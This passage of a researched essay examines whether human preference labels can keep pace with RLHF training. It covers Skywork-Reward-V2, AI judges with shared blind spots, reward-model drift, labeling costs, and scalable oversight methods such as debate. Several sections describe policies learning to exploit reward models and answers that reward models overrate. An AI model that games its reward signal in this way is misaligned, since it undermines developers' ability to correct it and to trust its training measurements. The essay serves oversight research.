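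These results also depend on the source of the human data. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made every model worse at helpful conversations than it was before training, while training on choices by raters who followed written guidelines steadily improved the models. Cleaning the Reddit data did not help. A Reddit comment can win votes by being funny or by appearing where many people see it.

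The main weakness is that an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored all the win rates. Two of the authors checked its verdicts on 50 comparisons per task. On conversations, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by more than ten points.

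The model that scored the results was not the one that labeled the training data, but two language models can still have similar preferences. For summaries, the scoring model was also instructed to ignore whether the text kept the writer's tone or sounded human-written, which may have disadvantaged models trained on people's choices.

The study is also better evidence about initial training than about relabeling, because the compared answers always came from an existing dataset or from the small Llama-based model, never from the policy in training. The human and AI datasets contained different answers as well as different labels, and the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, so some of the AI data's advantage may come from better answers rather than better judgments.

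### Spreading human labels over AI ones

Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the company Skywork AI instead used human labels to guide the AI judges. They started from 40 million existing preference pairs, nearly all containing AI-written text, and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 human-checked pairs. At an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000. On these figures, each human label supported about 260 pairs in the final data.

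The human labels entered the process in eight rounds:

1. The team trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on human-labeled ones.
2. For each human-labeled pair, a program retrieved similar unlabeled pairs. It took eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer. If the model had picked the right answer with 60% confidence, the program took four, and with 90% confidence it took one.
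3. Several AI judges labeled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included similar pairs that people had already judged, as examples.
4. The new labels went into the training data, and the next round began.

This procedure focuses labeling on the reward model's known mistakes. If people find 100 pairs that the reward model gets wrong, the AI judges can label up to 800 similar pairs.

Software then filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help. One filter used a reward model trained only on the human labels. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had reversed.

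In a test of the first round, human filtering of new pairs raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with AI judges alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the AI judges similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points over using them without examples. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data brought almost no gain.

How people did the labeling mattered as much as whether they did it at all. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. With AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, they improved it by 1.1. When they could also use search engines and other AI models, and followed a detailed protocol, the gain was 3.2 points. Each rater was still responsible for the final choice, but these labels were not purely human. The team also prioritized pairs with a fairly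 objective answer and discarded pairs the rater could not decide on.

Liu and colleagues then compared different labeling methods with their human-checked labels:

| Labeling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

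The last row may be too favorable, because the retrieved examples came from the same body of human labels that served as the answer key. The answer key also reflects AI help, but AI judges working alone still agreed with it least, especially on matters of taste.

If a human label costs 50 cents and a guided AI label costs 5 cents, as the paper assumes, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or a mix of 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels. Liu and colleagues worked with existing answers, though. A developer relabeling a changing policy would need new human labels for each kind of mistake that the existing examples do not cover.

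### Shared blind spots

An AI judge is useful for correcting a reward model only if it is right where the reward model is wrong. Its overall accuracy does not measure this. Suppose a reward model picks the wrong answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs. The table shows two AI judges that are each right 80% of the time.

| | Judge with unrelated errors | Judge with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 200 pairs the reward model gets wrong | 160 | 80 |
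| Right on the 800 pairs the reward model gets right | 640 | 720 |
| Right overall | 800 | 800 |

The first judge corrects the reward model on most of the pairs that need correction. The second gives the wrong label on 120 of them, so training on its labels would strengthen most of the reward model's mistakes. It would save a lot of human labor, but only on the 800 pairs that needed no correction.

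Some overlap between reward models and AI judges is likely, because both are usually language models trained on much of the same text. Singhal and colleagues' AI judges, for example, preferred answers from a policy trained only to write longer ones.

Liu and colleagues filtered their data with two of the company's older reward models, built on different base models. When the filter reversed a label, people agreed with the reversal 57% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. Requiring both models to agree gave 60%, though it should have helped if their mistakes were unrelated. After the team added new human labels, people agreed with 92% of reversals. This evidence is indirect and only suggestive, because these were reward models, not AI judges.

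Some AI judges can do better because they have information that the reward model lacks. A judge that runs a program or looks up a date does not have to rely on how convincing an answer sounds. Liu and colleagues found that AI models with such tools were more efficient and reliable than their own human raters on mathematics and coding, where the raters were often not experts. This suggests using AI judges for checkable claims and keeping human labels for taste, tone and other questions that can't be checked. Human examples of a mistake can also show the judge what to look for, but someone has to discover the mistake first.

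A developer might look for such mistakes by sending raters only the pairs on which the reward model and the AI judge disagree. In the example with shared blind spots, they disagree on 160 pairs, and checking those would uncover 80 of the reward model's 200 mistakes. The other 120 are among the 840 pairs on which the two agree. A random sample of 100 of those pairs would contain about 14 mistakes, which only people or a judge with better information could find.

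## Whether human relabeling can keep up

Some writers on AI safety think human judgment cannot keep pace with training. The blog post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that all available human labor will be too little to make AI systems behave reliably, so training has to get more out of each judgment. Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem* that people could eventually understand most single actions of an AI system if they studied them long enough. But the system takes many actions, so a developer has to budget human time for each one, and some faults will be too subtle to find in that time.

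Applied to relabeling, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training keeps moving the policy toward answers that the reward model misjudges.
2. Correcting the reward model takes new human labels.
3. The faster the policy trains, the more labels it needs each week.
4. Raters can supply only so many labels a week.
5. Beyond some speed, therefore, correction falls behind training.

If each round has to wait for labels on its own answers, the speed limit is

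$$\text{rounds per week} \le \min\left(\frac{\text{labels supplied per week}}{\text{labels needed per round}},\ \frac{1}{\text{turnaround in weeks}}\right)$$

A developer that receives 100,000 labels a week and needs 10,000 per round has enough for ten rounds a week, but it can complete only one if the labels take a week to arrive. Shlegeris also distinguishes between having too few labels and getting them too late.

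### Training without drift

Premise 1 may describe a current training practice that developers could change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace the drift to a feedback loop. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, but standard training ignores this and optimizes only for the current score. The policy then writes many answers of the kind the reward model overrates, and in their analysis, retraining on those answers can strengthen the error.

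The proposed remedy is a penalty on the policy, based on how an answer would shift the reward model at the next retraining. In theory, a policy that accounted for this shift would avoid answers that the reward model overrates and favor those it underrates. The penalty prevented the collapse in small controlled settings and in a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and it requires no additional labels.

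These are small tests, so the remedy weakens premise 1 without refuting it. In the analysis, the collapse was also most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted. A developer with such a model could have plenty of fresh labels and still reinforce the errors it was trying to remove.

The drift can also be fast. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A copy of each model scored that model's answers, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The scores the stronger model gave rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps.

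Stopping at the peak would avoid the fall, but it gives up most of the possible gain. The researchers measured the gain from training directly on around 100,000 of the expert's scores, and stopping at the peak achieved only 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for research plans. They also found the decline hard to reverse once it had started, so a correction helps less the later it comes.

### Corrections without people

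If a machine can judge the new answers, relabeling no longer depends on the number of human raters. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to compare professional work, and it agreed with their experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

Even so, they do not consider it a full substitute for the experts, and it may share the reward model's blind spots. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, ten models reviewed finished audit papers and corrected the errors they found. Average scores improved for every model, but some papers got worse.

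Premise 2 is therefore weakest where a program can check the answer. Ye and Benton deliberately chose tasks that no program can easily check, and their best methods still used new feedback from the expert every few hundred steps.

### Fewer labels per step

Ye and Benton's results quantify premise 3. One of their successful runs with Claude Haiku used 3,000 expert reviews to start and 1,500 more after every 250 training steps. At that rate, a developer would need 1,500 new reviews a day if it trained at 250 steps a day, and 6,000 if it trained at 1,000.

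The obvious way to keep up is to need fewer labels. That run used about a tenth as many expert reviews as training directly on the expert's scores, and doubling the reviews brought no further gain. The expert's written comments mattered, because when the researchers trained the story-scoring model on scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

Developers may also be buying more labels than they need. Ziegler and colleagues got similar results from 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels when they trained a model to continue stories in a given style. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the researchers suspect this result is due to noise. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more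 on each.

Better methods reduce the labels needed per step, but doubling the number of steps per week still doubles the labels needed per week. A tenfold increase in training speed would therefore cancel a tenfold reduction in labels per step. If training speed doubled every year, that would take a little over three years.

The 1,000-fold projection by Asghari and colleagues would break this pattern, because its gain grows as labels accumulate. But even their measured tenfold gain may not carry over to other settings. Ye and Benton tried selecting the answers on which the reward model's scores varied most, and also those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method beat a random sample. Both findings can be right, because Ye and Benton used only five to ten examples at a time to write better grading instructions, while Asghari and colleagues trained on thousands of choices.

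### A larger supply

The supply of raters is bounded in any given week, but it can grow, as Mercor's rapid expansion shows.

Labeling capacity grows more slowly when labels require rare expertise. A vendor can recruit thousands of careful readers in a month, but training a dermatologist takes years.

Whether there are enough labels also depends on how often raters are right. Experts in GDPval, a benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, agreed about as often as they would if each were right 82% of the time. Under the formula for mislabeled examples used earlier, a developer would need about ten times as many labels if accuracy fell to 60%, which would cancel the tenfold gain. As accuracy approaches 50%, the number of labels needed grows without limit.

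Human labels could become less accurate as the model improves. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that raters who cannot fully follow an answer may mark it down even if it is correct, or reward it if it is wrong but looks convincing. Asghari and colleagues also expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more complex.

### A chat assistant

The three cases below all assume that a developer runs one round a week, each round needs 100,000 comparisons, one rater judges each pair, and a full-time rater judges for 40 hours a week.

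Suppose each comparison for the chat assistant takes 419 seconds, as it did for CH-Wang and colleagues, whose raters read two long answers and a source document. The round would then take about 11,600 hours, or a week's work for 290 full-time raters. At $31 an hour, their pay would be about $360,000. Breaks, quality checks and the vendor's margin would raise the price to roughly $870,000 a week, or $45 million a year.

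A large developer can manage this. Llama 2's raters delivered about the same number of comparisons in an average week in 2023, although their comparisons were probably quicker to make. If label efficiency improved tenfold, 29 raters would be enough.

Daily rounds are harder, though they need no more raters if they only split the same 100,000 weekly comparisons into seven batches. If each daily round needs a full 100,000 comparisons, the developer needs about 2,000 raters and pays them $2.5 million a week, which is expensive but possible.

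Quality control is much harder to fit into a daily schedule. A careless rater gets through about 280 comparisons before the checks catch the problem. At this length, those comparisons take 33 hours of labeling, so with daily rounds, several days of bad labels will already have influenced the policy.

### Professional work

If each comparison instead takes an expert an hour, roughly the minimum for GDPval's comparisons of documents and spreadsheets, the same 100,000 comparisons need 2,500 full-time experts. At $111 an hour, their pay is $11.1 million a week. With the same allowance for breaks, checks and the vendor's margin, the developer would spend about $1.4 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion that each major developer reportedly spends on all its human-made data.

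The hourly rate is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues valued an average review of 109 minutes at $86, based on median wages in each occupation. That is $47 an hour, which would reduce the weekly pay to $4.7 million. They note that median wages probably understate what their experienced experts cost, and a developer that needs people at short notice will usually pay extra.

With a tenfold gain, 250 full-time experts, paid a total of $1.1 million a week, would be enough. Spread evenly over GDPval's 44 occupations, that is fewer than six people in each. But if all the answers were about skin disease, the developer would need 250 full-time dermatologists, or 1,000 working ten hours a week. The earlier example had 30 dermatologists, and a larger budget would do little to close that gap.

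### Agent work that takes a person days

Some of the graded tasks in GDPval would take a professional an estimated 100 hours, and the longest in the full set would take 605. If a policy learned to do tasks that take a person three working days (24 hours), each comparison would take about 6.5 hours, assuming that a review takes 27% as long as the task, as it did in GDPval. This is an extrapolation, because few review times have been measured for work of that length.

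The ratio of review time to task time could be higher. GDPval's task times were the experts' own estimates, which other experts then checked. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, other experts timed themselves on a sample of the tasks and took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. If GDPval's experts overestimated by the same proportion, reviews took a third as long as the tasks, and the 24-hour task would need eight hours of review.

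Review time does not have to grow in proportion to the task's length. A rater can skim a long report, but a fault in the first day's work may be hard to trace from the final result. According to an exchange in the comments on Shlegeris's post, someone rating an agent's code change may have to understand the relevant code, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, and may also need to read through the agent's steps.

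At 6.5 hours each, 100,000 comparisons take 650,000 hours, a week's work for 16,250 full-time experts. That is more than twice the hours people now work through Mercor each week. Paying the experts would cost $72 million a week.

No developer would buy labels on this scale, and Ye and Benton's results suggest that developers might not need to. A round of 1,500 expert reviews would take 9,750 hours, or a week's work for about 244 full-time experts, and cost $1.1 million in pay. Ye and Benton's experiment is at most an encouraging sign, because its "expert" was an AI model and the work under review was a plan of about 1,000 words.

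Fewer labels help only if each is right, and a rater may miss faults even after a long look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a reviewer needs $\kappa$ hours on average to find a fault that is there, the chance of finding it within $V$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

If a fault takes ten hours to find on average, a 6.5-hour review catches it 48% of the time. Catching it 90% of the time takes 23 hours, almost as long as the task itself takes. Lijo tested two of his model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers, so the formula is a rough guide to how human reviewers perform.

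Even showing that a policy needs no correction takes a lot of human review. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, reviewers must find no faults in about 300 works in a row before a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain one. In this case, that takes about 1,900 hours of reading, and the result means little if reviewers miss half the faults.

### Which limit comes first

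The table shows how many full-time people each case needs and their total weekly pay. The figures for daily rounds are based on the assumption that each round needs as many labels as a weekly one.

| Case | Weekly rounds | Weekly rounds, tenfold gain | Daily rounds | Daily rounds, tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 290 people, $0.36 million | 29 people, $0.04 million | 2,040 people, $2.5 million | 204 people, $0.25 million |
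| Professional work | 2,500 people, $11 million | 250 people, $1.1 million | 17,500 people, $78 million | 1,750 people, $7.8 million |
| Three-day agent work | 16,250 people, $72 million | 1,625 people, $7.2 million | 113,750 people, $505 million | 11,375 people, $51 million |

For the chat assistant, turnaround is the first limit a developer meets. The developer can afford the labels and find the raters, but it can't check the raters' work and use it within a day. Needing fewer labels hardly shortens that delay.

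For professional work in many fields, cost is the first limit at 100,000 comparisons a week. A tenfold gain in efficiency removes that limit for weekly rounds, but daily rounds would bring the cost back to nearly $1 billion a year. In a single narrow field, the limit is the number of qualified people.

For agent work, the full 100,000 comparisons are too expensive. Even after a tenfold gain, they would cost about $900 million a year, which is most of a large developer's budget. A developer can afford 1,500 careful reviews instead, but the first limit it reaches is then probably the raters' ability to judge, because finding some faults takes nearly as long as doing the work.

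Daily relabeling rounds are not feasible for agent work at any price, because a 6.5-hour comparison fills most of a working day and specialists often have only about ten hours a week to give. Agents can be much faster. In *FinancialAuditBench*, the typical run took 7 to 12 minutes on tasks that would take an auditor an estimated 2 to 12 hours. Nearly all of the turnaround would therefore be spent waiting for people.

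### Slowing training to the pace of labels

A developer can avoid falling behind by making training wait for new human labels, as Ziegler and colleagues' program did. The reward model therefore doesn't have to go out of date, but training guided by human judgment can go no faster than people can judge.

The wait is about a week in the chat case but can be much longer for the agent work. Suppose 50 qualified specialists each work ten hours a week. They supply 500 hours a week, so a round of 1,500 reviews takes 19.5 weeks. If each round also needs a week of training, the developer completes about two and a half rounds a year.

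While specialists review legal or medical work, the developer can keep training the model on mathematics and code, which programs can check. This makes the wait much less disruptive, but it also lets the model's measurable skills improve faster than the qualities that only people can judge.

Competition makes long waits hard to sustain. If a rival replaces the specialists with AI judges and completes a round every week, it finishes 26 rounds in six months, while the developer that waits for specialists finishes one. The rival's model will probably look better on anything its judges can measure. If both companies want the same 50 specialists, the one that pays less waits even longer.

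A company that skips relabeling can lose customers if the result is annoying, repetitive or obviously wrong. Users spent less time with the version of Meta's chat characters that seems to have moved too far from what its reward model could score. A company is much less likely to lose customers over faults that neither users nor AI judges notice, such as a plausible legal argument that would fail in court two years later. Pausing for human labels is therefore hardest to justify commercially where those labels would add most. A rule or agreement that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of waiting, but it would have to define what counts as enough human review.

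Waiting also doesn't help when no available rater can judge the work. Researchers have proposed using AI models to make the judgment easier. In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in 2018, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which made the better case. Asghari and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which a model explains why one answer is better and a person checks the explanation. With either method, a person would judge an argument instead of spending longer studying the work.

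Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes a way to test such methods before AI systems surpass people in general. Researchers pick tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and current models cannot do alone, then check whether ordinary people with a model's help can reach the specialists' answers. Ye and Benton used a scaled-down version of this design. The design depends on specialists whose answers are reliable, so it can't directly test cases where nobody can judge the answers.

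*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones as a game. Each player has a rating, as in chess, that depends on its general ability, and the supervisor's chance of success depends on both ratings. If this is right, a developer whose policy is improving faster than its supervisors needs better supervisors, and giving the existing ones more time will help only while they can still follow the policy's work.
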